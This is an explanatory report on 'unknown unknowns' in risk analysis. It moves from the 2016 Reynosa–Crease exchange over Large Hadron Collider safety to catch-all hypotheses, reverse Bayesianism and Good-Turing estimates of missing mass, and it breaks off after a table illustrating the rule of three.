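# Unknown Unknowns: What Risk Analysis Can Say About Them, and Whether Unquantified Catastrophic Risks Can Justify Restricting Research

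## What is an unknown unknown, and what is the dispute about?

An unknown unknown is a possibility that is missing from an analyst's list of what might happen, so the analyst has not estimated its likelihood or the harm it would do. Risk analysts face this problem whenever they assess something new, such as a reactor design, a chemical or a physics experiment, and they disagree about how to handle it. Some hold that unlisted dangers cannot be treated statistically, while others hold that an analyst can estimate, or at least bound, their total probability without identifying any of them. A second dispute is about whether anyone should hold back from a piece of research or a technology because of a danger that nobody can credibly quantify.

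Both disagreements appear in a short exchange from 2016 about the Large Hadron Collider, the machine near Geneva in which the physics laboratory CERN collides subatomic particles at very high energies. Peter Reynosa, a poet and painter from San Francisco, set out the worry in *Why Physics Experiments at the Subatomic Level May Cause 'Unknown Unknowns'* (2016), which he posted on HuffPost's open contributor platform. The news had already covered critics' warnings that the collider might produce microscopic black holes or a form of "strange matter" that would eat away the Earth. Reynosa did not base his case on these warnings. He reported that physicists at CERN and elsewhere had examined them and found nothing to fear, partly because cosmic rays strike the Earth at higher energies every day and do no harm.

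He argued that this kind of checking works only for dangers that somebody has already described. When Edward Teller suggested that the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere, Hans Bethe could study the suggestion and rule it out. But Marie Curie worked with radioactive material for years without knowing that it was bad for her. Reynosa thought a collider was especially likely to produce a surprise like Curie's, since physicists build colliders to make things nobody has seen. He added that whole scientific communities have been wrong before, as nearly all cosmologists were for most of the twentieth century in expecting the expansion of the universe to be slowing down. He also thought that a clean record so far offers little reassurance when each new experiment differs from the last. He wrote that unknown unknowns "cannot be calculated" and that each major experiment is to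 some degree a game of Russian roulette. He concluded that nobody could stop the danger and that people would have to live with it, and he did not ask anyone to close the collider.

Robert Crease replied that October in *Unknown unknowns* (2016), a column for the magazine *Physics World*, calling the whole form of argument a fallacy. He wrote that someone who appeals to unknown unknowns treats a lack of evidence for doing something as a reason to proceed as though the evidence existed. In the fable, the hen Chicken Little is hit by an acorn and announces that the sky is falling. Crease compared the appeal to unknown unknowns to a new Chicken Little raising the alarm because an acorn *could have* hit her.

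Crease then considered the objection that theoretical physicists had found at least a little evidence of a threat. They had studied whether collisions might create black holes or "strangelets" (particles of strange matter) that consume other matter, and had concluded that the probability was not zero. Crease rejected the objection by distinguishing two kinds of probability. An "established" probability comes from sound principles and from data on how often things actually happen, as with coin tosses or human mortality. A "fictive" probability comes from assuming some principles and starting conditions and working out what would follow, with no data from relevantly similar experiments. He thought it folly to act on the fictive kind. Someone could surely invent a theory on which poetry has a non-zero chance of driving people to mass murder, he argued, and nobody would ban poets because of it.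 He also worried that the same argument could be used to ban mobile phones, vaccines and genetically modified crops, and he held that investigating the world is far safer than leaving it uninvestigated. Crease wrote as if Reynosa wanted the collider shut down. Reynosa had not asked for that, although other people had gone to court to stop the machine from starting.

Both men took the phrase from Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary. When asked about Iraq and terrorism in February 2002, he told reporters that "there are also unknown unknowns—the ones we don't know we don't know". Engineers and defence contractors had used the phrase long before. Jonathan Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to a 1969 Senate hearing on the cost of military contracts. People were already shortening it to "unk-unk" by then. In his memoir,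 *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalled picking up a variant from William Graham, a former head of NASA.

### Four conditions that people confuse

Suppose a family has just bought an old house and wants to know what could go wrong with it.

A homeowner's insurer has records from tens of thousands of similar houses, which show that about one in a hundred has a burst pipe in a given year. The risk of a burst pipe is a known probability, or as close to one as people usually get.

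Suppose a neighbour's oak leans over a family's roof. Nobody has records of similar trees in similar soil, and two tree surgeons give very different guesses about how likely it is to fall. The family faces Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, because they can list the possible outcomes but cannot determine their probabilities.

The surveyor lists the old wiring as a minor defect to be dealt with some day, but it is overheating behind the plaster and will probably start a fire within a few years. The fire is an underappreciated risk because the surveyor listed it but judged it much less likely than it was.

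Finally, a harmful gas is seeping from the rock under the house into the bedrooms, and nobody yet knows that rock can release such a gas. The gas is an unknown unknown. It does not appear in the surveyor's report, the insurer's tables or the family's worries.

After either the fire or the illness, the family may say that nobody saw it coming, but the two cases call for different remedies. A second electrician could have corrected the estimate for the wiring, which was already in the report, but rechecking the items in the report would not have revealed the gas. Rumsfeld described the attacks of 11 September 2001 as perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown that America had experienced. If any analyst had written down the possibility of hijackers using airliners as missiles but thought it too remote to pursue, the attacks were an underappreciated risk rather than an unknown unknown. The label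 also depends on whose list of risks one means. David Barnhart remarked, in the correspondence that Lighter was answering, that what is unknown to one group may be familiar to another. A local geologist, for example, might know about the gas.

Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, makes most of these distinctions with a casino and a jungle. A gambler at a fair roulette table can calculate every probability that matters to her. An explorer entering a jungle where no human has been knows that there are tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess the chance of an attack, and the jungle probably also holds dangerous species that nobody has described. It helps to distinguish the tigers from the undescribed species, because an explorer can prepare for tigers, but some writers use "uncertainty" for both. Hansson complains that risk analysts, his own colleagues,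 suffer from what he calls the tuxedo syndrome, meaning that they treat decisions about new technology like bets at the roulette table and so come to believe that they know what the dangers are and how big they are.

The line between known and unknown probabilities is less clear than the casino example suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the only clear cases of known probability are idealised dice and coins, and anyone who treats a real decision that way is choosing to simplify it. The philosopher Dominic Roser, quoted in the essay *Risk and uncertainty*, rejects the division into cases where people have probabilities and cases where they have none. The pipe and the oak still differ in practice, even if only in degree. In this report, an "unquantified risk" is any danger, listed or not, for which no credible probability is available, which includes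 both the oak and the gas.

### What a probability needs

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the usual rules of probability in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) summarizes them. The analyst first writes down the sample space, the complete set of possible outcomes. For one throw of a die, it is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. She then gives each event a probability of zero or more, and the whole set a probability of 1. When two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their probabilities. If each face of the die has a probability of 1/6, the probability of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, or one half.

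An unlisted possibility causes trouble because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose someone thinks a coin can only land heads or tails, and gives each a probability of one half. If the coin can also land on its edge, with some small probability *e*, then heads and tails must add up to 1 − *e*, so at least one of her numbers was too high. She never considered the edge, but her numbers are the same as if she had ruled it out. She can add an entry for "anything else", but she has to choose its probability herself, because Kolmogorov's rules fix only the values of the whole set and the empty set.

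So the numbers have to come from somewhere else, and one source is frequency. We can count how often the event has happened in a long run of similar cases, as the insurer did with the pipes, but we first have to decide which cases count as similar. A non-smoking male philosophy professor who wants to know his chance of living to eighty belongs to the classes of men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and the proportion who reach eighty differs from class to class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Richard von Mises, who defended a strict version of the frequency view, concluded that the probability of death for a single person has no meaning.

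The other source is degree of belief. On this view, a person's probability for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If her prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can combine bets to guarantee her a loss. Suppose fire and flood cannot both happen, and she prices a bet on fire at 0.2, a bet on flood at 0.2, and a bet on "fire or flood" at 0.3. The opponent can buy the combined bet from her for 0.3 and sell her the separate ones for 0.4 in total. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so he keeps 0.1. Following the rules protects her from this, but her beliefs can be consistent and still have nothing to do with the evidence.

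This is why it matters to ask for a *credible* probability. Anyone can produce a consistent number for a danger that she can describe, and Crease's objection to fictive probabilities is in effect an objection to treating such numbers as if they came from counting. Professional risk analysts would agree with part of this. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* reports that their standard model treats probabilities as objective frequencies or physical tendencies, not merely degrees of belief. Followers of the degree-of-belief view answer that every decision is a kind of bet, so people act on such numbers whether or not they write them down.

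Both camps have trouble putting a number on a single unlisted danger, because people can't count past cases of something they haven't identified or price a bet on an event they can't describe. If any number is available, it will have to be for unlisted dangers taken together.

Analysts want these numbers mainly to calculate expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Hansson gives an example in which an operation has a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of a different accident that kills one. The expected loss is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths. Suppose there is a third kind of accident, which nobody has thought of, that has a one in 100,000 chance of happening and would kill 10,000 people. It adds 0.1 deaths, so the true expected loss is 0.17. The analyst's estimate is less than half of that because it omits the third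 accident, even though her arithmetic is correct.

A wrong number for a listed danger can cause a similar error in the total risk. Hansson quotes a 1985 estimate by Cohen that the worst reactor meltdown normally considered, with 50,000 deaths and a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year, contributes only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. If that probability were a hundred times too low, the same meltdown would account for about two thirds of the total. Some people also doubt that expected loss is the right measure. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a serious harm before anyone has established it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths both come to one expected death, but supporters of the principle would give priority to preventing the larger disaster.

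### Two questions

The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether anyone can say anything quantitative about dangers that nobody has identified. The second is whether a danger without a credible estimate can justify restricting research, whether or not anyone has identified it. Either answer to the first question is consistent with either answer to the second, but people tend to treat giving up on an estimate as if it settled what to do.

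- Someone can answer no to both, as Crease comes close to doing when he sees no evidence in an appeal to unknown unknowns and would keep the collider running.
- Someone can despair of a number and still favour a restriction, as Hansson does when he says that it would not be irrational to keep a genetically altered earthworm out of the soil, even after its makers had answered every specific worry, because it might have effects that nobody had thought of.
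- An insurer could work out from old claims how much to add to each premium for losses that nobody foresaw, and still insist that no government should ban anything until somebody produces a figure for the danger.
- A drug regulator could publish the rate at which approved medicines have turned out to have harms that no trial had listed, and still hold back a drug so unlike the earlier ones that the rate is no guide to it.

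In his HuffPost post, Reynosa firmly answers only the question about knowledge, and his answer is closer to Crease's view than either man's tone suggests. Reynosa thought nobody could calculate the danger. Crease offered no calculation of it and distrusted even the figures physicists had worked out for specific dangers they had identified.

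## Can a probability be given to something nobody has thought of?

Suppose an engineer has to explain why a pump broke down. She knows of three possible causes and gives a worn seal a probability of 0.5, a blocked inlet 0.3 and a faulty motor 0.2. These add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a cause she has never heard of. The obvious fix is to add a catch-all, "something not on this list", and move some of the probability to it. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that makes sense.

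### Lists with something missing

Some critics object that assigning probabilities requires a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody has outside games of chance. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, trace the objection to Frank Knight and later economists such as G. L. S. Shackle. Knight argued in 1921 that people in business can seldom measure the probabilities they need.

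Shackle gave up probability for this purpose and proposed rating each outcome by how surprised a person would be if it happened, on a scale from "totally possible" to "impossible". These ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so two rival outcomes can both be totally possible, and a newly discovered one can be added without lowering either rating. Probabilities must add up to one, so any probability given to the residual hypothesis, Shackle's term for whatever is not on the list, has to be taken from the listed outcomes, although nobody knows what the residual hypothesis contains.

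The most influential theory of rational choice, published by Leonard Savage in 1954, assumes that the decision maker has a complete list of possible events before she chooses. Svetlova and van Elst point out that a probability distribution over this list expresses her ignorance of *which* event will occur and cannot include an event missing from the list. Savage knew about this restriction and meant the theory for what he called small worlds, decisions in which a person can set out everything that matters beforehand. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), John Kay and Mervyn King accuse economists and risk modellers of forgetting the restriction and using small-world methods on problems that nobody can set out in full.

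The best reply is that people can describe an outcome without describing how it comes about. Once the physicists have made a final list of every way they can think of that an experiment might destroy the Earth, "this experiment destroys the Earth in a way not on the list" is a definite event, which will either happen or not. The engineer can likewise bet that her pump broke down from an unlisted cause, and settle the bet by taking the pump apart. The list has to be written with some care. If it includes "faulty motor" and she finds a kind of motor fault that nobody has seen before, she and the other party may disagree about who won.

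Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), doubt that a catch-all is always this clear. "None of the above" means everything except the listed items, so a person who uses the phrase seems to need some grasp of everything, including possibilities she cannot put into words. They admit that this requirement may be too strict, since people hold opinions about all sorts of things they could not spell out. Their doubt also has more force for a physicist who speaks of "some true theory that nobody has formulated" than for the engineer. The engineer knows what a broken pump is and only has to divide breakdowns into those with a listed cause and the rest, whereas the physicist has no such boundary to point to.

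An event can be clearly defined even if nobody knows its probability. Hansson writes that no method can identify every chain of events leading to a major accident in a reactor or any other complex system, and concludes that analysts cannot find the total risk by adding up the chains they have identified. Evidence about the remaining risk therefore has to come from somewhere else. If a factory's operators know how often its pumps break down for any reason, they can subtract the breakdowns explained by listed causes to find how many have unlisted causes. We can't measure a failure rate across many Earths, but the long record of harmless cosmic rays provides similar evidence. It is evidence against any danger that depends only on the energy of the collision, including dangers nobody has named, but not against dangers that depend on some other feature of the machine.

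### An entry that predicts nothing

The philosopher Abner Shimony, an early advocate of the catch-all hypothesis, argued in 1970 that every list of hypotheses should end with "something else." A different objection applies here, which is that evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis according to how well the hypothesis predicted it, and "something else" does not predict anything in particular.

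Bayes' rule makes the trouble visible. To find the new probability of a hypothesis, the engineer multiplies its old probability by the probability that the evidence would appear if the hypothesis were true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose she has put 0.9 on her listed causes together and 0.1 on the catch-all, and she then notices a smell of burning. She knows that the listed causes produce such a smell one time in five. Write *L* for the probability of the smell given an unlisted cause. The new probability of the catch-all is

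0.1 × *L* / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × *L*).

If unlisted causes never produce the smell, the probability that the cause is unlisted falls to 0. If they produce it one time in five, the probability stays at 0.1, and if they always produce it, the probability rises to about 0.36. She does not know what the unlisted causes are, so she has no grounds for choosing *L* and cannot say whether the smell should make her more or less confident in her list.

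The objection is right about evidence like this, but other evidence has a clearer effect. Suppose she finds something that the listed causes would produce only one time in a thousand. Even if an unlisted cause would produce it just one time in a hundred, the probability of the catch-all rises from 0.1 to a little over one half. Evidence that is very unlikely under every listed cause therefore supports the catch-all across a wide range of values for *L*, so she does not have to pick one. The catch-all is also easier to test if it is tied to an outcome. If a hundred pumps run for a year without failing from an unlisted cause, that is evidence against the claim "Pumps like this often fail within a year from unlisted causes." The claim "Some unformulated theory of physics is true" can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict a particular outcome.

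Philosophers have tried to give the catch-all more structure. Steele and Stefánsson describe a proposal by Patrick Maher, who gave each theory that scientists had yet to formulate its own placeholder and probability. Leah Henderson and her colleagues arranged hypotheses in a hierarchy whose abstract upper levels stay fixed while scientists fill in the lower ones. Steele and Stefánsson object that such schemes limit in advance what a person can later discover. A single unstructured catch-all avoids that limit, but it may be so abstract that they question the point of attributing a belief in it to anyone.

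### Numbers that nobody counted

Crease would object to 0.1 however the engineer used it, because it is a fictive probability and he wanted people to act only on established ones. His reason was that anyone can make up such a number. The engineer could equally have written 0.01 or 0.3, and an activist or politician who wants a vaccine withdrawn can invent a number as easily as she can. Crease likened acting on such possibilities to shooting a suspect who shows no sign of ill intent and explaining, "You never know!"

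Few important decisions would pass his test, however. Hansson gives the example of a car maker that wants to know how often an airbag will fail to release. It can count failures in cars already on the road, but it can use those figures for a new model only if the construction is essentially unchanged, which somebody has to judge. Most types of reactor in use when Hansson wrote in 2005 had never had a serious accident, so nobody could have counted accidents before deciding whether to run them.

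Even a probability calculated from good records may depend on an assumption that nobody has checked against data. Hansson imagines an accident that happens only if two safety valves fail in the same year. Records show that each valve has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 250,000, but that is correct only if the failures are independent, and they may not be if the same careless mechanic serviced both valves. If whenever one valve failed the other did too, the probability of both failing would be 1 in 500.

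A more general answer to the demand for counts is that every decision is a kind of bet, a view that owes much to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Someone who starts up a new kind of machine without allowing for unlisted faults is in effect betting that such faults are too rare or too mild to matter.

Crease's own confidence that the collider is safe has the same problem. If cosmic-ray collisions are similar enough to collisions in the machine, physicists have data from relevant cases, and the judgement that the machine is safe has some claim to count as established. But physicists inferred that similarity from theory, not from a count of past colliders. If the two are not similar enough, the reassurance is as fictive as the alarm. His claim that investigation is safer than ignorance also compares two risks without giving a frequency for either. Crease could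 answer that he needs no probability of safety, because whoever wants to stop an experiment should have to produce the evidence. That may be a sensible rule about the burden of proof, but it does not establish how likely an accident is.

His distinction survives only as a difference in the quality of estimates. Svetlova and van Elst illustrate this with two coins, an example from the economist David Schmeidler. Somebody has tossed one coin many times and found it fair, but nobody has ever tossed the other. A person may give heads a probability of one half for both coins and still be much less willing to bet on the untested one. Some economists therefore allow a range for the untested coin, such as 45 to 55 per cent, instead of a single figure. A range is a more honest way to report a weak estimate, but it does not solve the problem of the missing item, because most theories that use ranges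 still assume that heads and tails are the only possibilities.

### Keeping the old ratios

If the engineer discovers a fourth cause, she has to decide how to revise the probabilities of the other three. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives a rule for this. Ordinary Bayesian learning can rule out possibilities, but it can't raise a probability from zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability and zero times anything is zero.

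Karni and Vierø build the sample space from two lists, the actions open to a person and the consequences she can imagine. Each point pairs every action with one consequence, so two actions and two consequences give 2 × 2 = 4 points. If she learns of a third consequence, there are 3 × 3 = 9 points. If she learns of a third action instead, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. They suggest that Columbus would have allowed for drowning, turning back, losing some ships and reaching India, but could not have allowed for finding a new continent.

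A person can also be familiar with an action and a consequence without realizing that one could lead to the other. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, hospital doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about yellow fever but had no idea that the bowls could help spread it.

Reverse Bayesianism is the requirement that old possibilities keep their ratios when the list grows. In symbols, if *A* and *B* were both on the old list,

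P_new(*A*) / P_new(*B*) = P_old(*A*) / P_old(*B*).

The argument for the rule is about preferences between bets. Suppose the engineer cares only about average winnings. Before the discovery she is indifferent between a bet that pays £3 if the seal failed and one that pays £5 if the inlet was blocked, since 0.5 × 3 and 0.3 × 5 both equal 1.5. She then learns from the manufacturer about a fourth cause. Neither bet pays anything if that is the true cause, and the payouts in the other cases are unchanged. Karni and Vierø take it as an axiom that her preference between the bets should then stay the same. She can remain indifferent only if she still considers a failed seal five thirds as likely as a blocked inlet.

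So if the engineer gives the new cause a probability of *n*, she multiplies each old number by 1 − *n*. With *n* at 0.10, the seal goes from 0.5 to 0.45, the inlet from 0.3 to 0.27 and the motor from 0.2 to 0.18. These add up to 0.90, and their ratios are still 5 to 3 to 2. If she later rules the new cause out, she divides each number by 0.90 and gets the original numbers back. That last step is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the rule is named for doing it in reverse.

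She had to supply the 0.10 herself. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of the new event, and they answer that ordinary Bayesian theory does not predict a person's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but it also means that the theory cannot be used to find the size of an unlisted risk.

### Expecting to be surprised

Oddly, the engineer in this account is certain before each discovery that her list is complete, however many times she has been wrong. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2017, Karni and Vierø (2014) instead assume she knows that she may be missing something. They add a consequence, *x*, meaning "none of the above", which may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none.

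They illustrate it with a patient who has to choose between two medicines. Doctors have used one for years. The other is new and did better in trials. Each can succeed, fail, or have an effect that nobody has foreseen, *x*. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 points in the sample space, four of which contain no *x*. The patient is sure that the old medicine has no unforeseen effects, but she is less sure about the new one.

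Karni and Vierø allow only bets that people can settle once the uncertainty is over. Someone can promise to deliver an unknown consequence if it turns up, since by then everyone will know what it is, but can't promise to deliver it whatever happens, because there may not be one. Karni and Vierø use preferences over such bets to derive a probability for *x* and a value that expresses how much the patient fears or welcomes the unknown.

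Suppose success is worth 1 to her and failure 0. She gives the old medicine a 0.6 chance of success, and the new one 0.7 for success, 0.2 for failure and 0.1 for *x*. If she is neutral about surprises and values *x* at 0, the new medicine is better by 0.7 to 0.6. If she dreads them and values *x* at −2, the new medicine is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and she takes the old one. She might still bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed. Karni and Vierø point out that this combination reveals that she considers *x* possible, because someone who thought only success and failure were possible would have no reason to bet on one medicine and take the other.

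The same device works for a person who has merely forgotten something. A traveller choosing between a train and a car may overlook a consequence she knows about, and she can reserve some probability for having done so. This partly answers the complaint about small worlds, because a decision maker can use a small list and include an entry for the chance that the list is too small.

The theory is less restrictive when *x* turns into something definite. The listed possibilities must keep their ratios to one another, but the probability of the catch-all may rise or fall. Suppose the engineer gives her three listed causes probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, with 0.10 for anything else, and then finds a fourth cause. Her probabilities for the first three must stay in the ratio 5:3:2, but her new probability for anything else can be above or below 0.10.

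| After the discovery | Seal | Inlet | Motor | Fourth cause | Still unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks less remains to be found | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| She thinks as much remains as before | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| She thinks more remains than she had supposed | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Karni and Vierø think each of these reactions can be reasonable, depending on the circumstances. Explorers who mapped a new region of the Earth had fewer regions left to find, but when scientists discovered atoms and the structure of DNA, they settled some old questions and learned how much else they did not understand. An analyst who discovers a new danger cannot tell from the theory which kind of discovery she has made.

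### Discoveries that favour one old possibility over another

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios often stay the same, but deny that rationality always requires it. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, a possibility that had not occurred to him.

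Some invented numbers show how the rule fails. Before the suggestion, he gives "affair" 0.8, "warm friends" 0.1 and "mere acquaintances" 0.1. Afterwards he gives the party 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 divides as before, with 0.32 for an affair and 0.04 for each of the other two. If people who plan a party together are warm friends, the party's 0.6 also counts towards "warm friends", which rises to 0.64. An affair used to be eight times as likely as a warm friendship and is now half as likely, even though he has made no mistake.

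A defender could adopt a weaker rule, under which the old ratios need to hold only if the new possibility turns out to be false. The man's numbers obey it, since without the party they are still 8 to 1 to 1. Steele and Stefánsson use a different example to challenge this rule. Someone thinks tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises, for the first time, that its language may be easy or difficult. The owner of the cinema has simple tastes, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. If she now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and thinks a thriller has a 0.7 chance with easy language and 0.3 with difficult, then the probability of a thriller is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. She has only divided the old possibilities more finely, without adding a new kind of film, so the weaker rule would have kept the thriller at 0.5.

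The engineer could easily face such a case. If she learns that the factory's new lubricant dissolves rubber, she should suspect the seal more, rather than cut all her probabilities by a tenth.

Steele and Stefánsson consider the reply that the filmgoer was merely careless and should have expected a simple film all along. They answer that she knew most of what she needed to infer this, but lacked a link that she got by becoming aware of something. Another reply divides the change into two steps. The person first adds the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then learns something about the world in the ordinary way, and it is this learning that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps for the person to learn from.

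Other writers have developed the two-step idea anyway. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) has a person first extend her beliefs to the larger list and then update them in the ordinary way. The rule about ratios holds for the whole change only when the updating leaves her probabilities unchanged. In the birthday party example, one could say that the man adds the party to his list and then reconsiders what he saw at the door. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos replies to similar counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. He also proposes two stages, but in his version a person first revises her picture of what the possibilities are and then extends her probabilities to cover it. He thinks philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can say whether reverse Bayesianism is right about the second.

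It also matters who points out the new possibility. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), one party offers terms to another whose costs she does not know, and he may tell her about kinds of cost she had never considered. He may have a reason for telling her, so the paper applies the ratio rule only to possibilities that she cannot rule out after considering his motives. For example, if a manufacturer tells the engineer about a fault found only in a rival's pumps, she gets a new possibility to add to her list and some evidence about the manufacturer.

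The two-step accounts preserve the rule by applying it to only one part of the change. It probably belongs there, but this restriction makes it less useful to a risk analyst, who usually learns of a new danger and how it bears on the old ones at the same time. She can keep the old ratios if the discovery doesn't bear on them, but she has to judge whether it does.

### How large should the catch-all be?

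A coherent person can still give a probability to something nobody has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson, who are the most doubtful about catch-alls, accept that people may have them and deny only that reason clearly requires everyone to. Coherence also limits how high the probability can be, because an experiment cannot be more likely to destroy the Earth by an unlisted route than to destroy it at all. Any evidence that keeps the total probability small therefore keeps the catch-all probability small too.

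Below that limit, consistency does not determine the probability. One analyst can give an unlisted disaster a chance of one in a thousand and another can give it one in a trillion without either breaking a rule in this section. Choosing between them requires evidence about how often lists of this kind turn out to be incomplete. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose model Steele and Stefánsson mention, base the probability of the catch-all on the agent's past experience of having missed things. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers a person who draws objects one at a time without knowing how many kinds there are. She may revise her estimate of the chance of a new kind even when she draws a familiar one. An engineer who finds that ten of a hundred earlier breakdowns had causes missing from the list in use at the time has a reason to give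 a probability of 0.1 that the next one will too, but there is no comparable record of experiments that might have destroyed the Earth.

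## Can a record of past events show how much remains unseen?

An engineer can use past surprises to predict the next one by counting how many old breakdowns had causes missing from her list, but she needs the list as it stood before each breakdown. Statisticians have a method that needs only a record of what happened. Alan Turing's team found it while deciphering the German Enigma code in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

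*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) introduces the problem with a traveller who has seen zebras six times, elephants three times and a lion once. She wants to know the chance that the next animal will belong to a species she has not seen. The Good-Turing estimator gives an estimate of one in ten, because one of her ten sightings was of a species she had seen only once.

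A sample can be used to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all event types that have not yet appeared in it. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives a small example. If someone draws three times from the letters a, b, c and d and gets b, c, b, the missing mass is the probability of a plus the probability of d. It can be estimated without knowing that a and d exist. One letter, c, appeared exactly once in three draws, so the estimate is 1/3.

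### Leaving out one report at a time

Suppose the engineer has sorted her company's 1,000 incident reports by type of fault. Most types appear many times, but 24 appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report will be of a new type is 24/1,000, or 2.4%.

It may seem odd that the types seen once should carry this information. The reason becomes clear if she tests her own record.

1. She takes one report out of the pile and pretends that it has not arrived yet.
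2. She checks whether its type appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, the report would have been a surprise.
3. She puts it back and does the same with each of the other reports.
4. She divides the number of surprises by 1,000.

A report counts as a surprise only if no other report is of the same type, so there are 24 surprises. She can skip the test and count the types that appear once.

Strictly, the test measures how often a report would be of a type new to someone who had seen 999 others. A type with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* reports with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Dividing by *n* and summing over all types gives the estimate's average value, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). This is also the average missing mass after *n* − 1 reports, because each type contributes its probability *p* whenever it is absent from all *n* − 1 reports. One more report cannot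 raise the missing mass, and on average lowers it by at most 1/*n*. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, here by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The 2.4% applies only to the next report. If the missing mass really is 2.4%, the chance that at least one of the next hundred reports will be of a type absent from the first thousand is 1 − 0.976^100, or about 91%. The missing mass also includes types that somebody has thought of but that haven't happened yet. A boiler explosion may have been on the company's list of dangers for decades, but it belongs to the missing mass until a boiler explodes. As long as the list includes every type already seen, the probability that the next report is of an unlisted type can't be larger than the missing mass, and it may be much smaller.

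### How far off the estimate can be

*On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) gives a guarantee that holds however many types there are and however common each one is. The chance that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by *e* or more is at most

exp(−*n* *e*²).

For 95% confidence, the engineer sets this equal to 0.05. With *n* = 1,000, *e*² is about 3/1,000 and *e* is about 0.055, so she must allow about 5.5 percentage points above the expected value.

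That expected value is an average over all the sets of 1,000 reports that the same factory might have produced. The engineer has only one set, so her 2.4% is an estimate of that average. Bounds on the gap between her estimate and the actual missing mass are looser. Rajaraman and colleagues quote an early bound that, for 1,000 reports and 95% confidence, is more than 200 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. A later bound in Maurer's paper is about 25 points.

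She can get a tighter bound by using the order in which the reports arrived. Maurer also proves a bound based on how many of the last *m* reports were of a new type when they arrived. If 15 of the last 500 (3%) were new, she can say with 95% confidence that the missing mass is below about 7.7%.

These figures allow for the worst case, and the error is usually smaller. Rajaraman and colleagues give a formula for it that uses the number of types seen once and the number seen twice. If ten types appear twice in the engineer's reports, her 2.4% is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. In the worst case the typical error is about 2.5 points, and *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives a full proof of this value. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares Good-Turing with newer estimators designed to have less bias or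 a smaller squared error. But Rajaraman and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a typical error much below 1.6 points from 1,000 observations.

A company that wants to know whether unfamiliar faults make up 2% or 10% of its repairs can tolerate an error of a point or two. But the method is useless for a danger with a probability of one in a million, because an allowance of 5.5 percentage points is 55,000 times larger. The allowance also shrinks slowly as the record grows. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) restates the guarantee as a required sample size, which grows with 1/*e*², where *e* is the allowance. To reduce the allowance to one in a million, the engineer would need about three trillion reports. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, proved a tighter bound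 that depends on how many types turn up at least twice. If about 40 types do so in 1,000 reports, the allowance falls from 5.5 points to about 2.5, which is still far too large for rare dangers.

### When nothing has happened yet

A record with no surprises in it supports a stronger claim. Suppose the engineer writes her list of faults first and then watches *n* breakdowns, all of which have causes on the list. If each breakdown has a probability *p* of having an unlisted cause, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. She looks for the value of *p* at which so clean a record would come up only one time in twenty:

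(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3.00/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on its probability.

| Trials without the event | 95% upper bound on its probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
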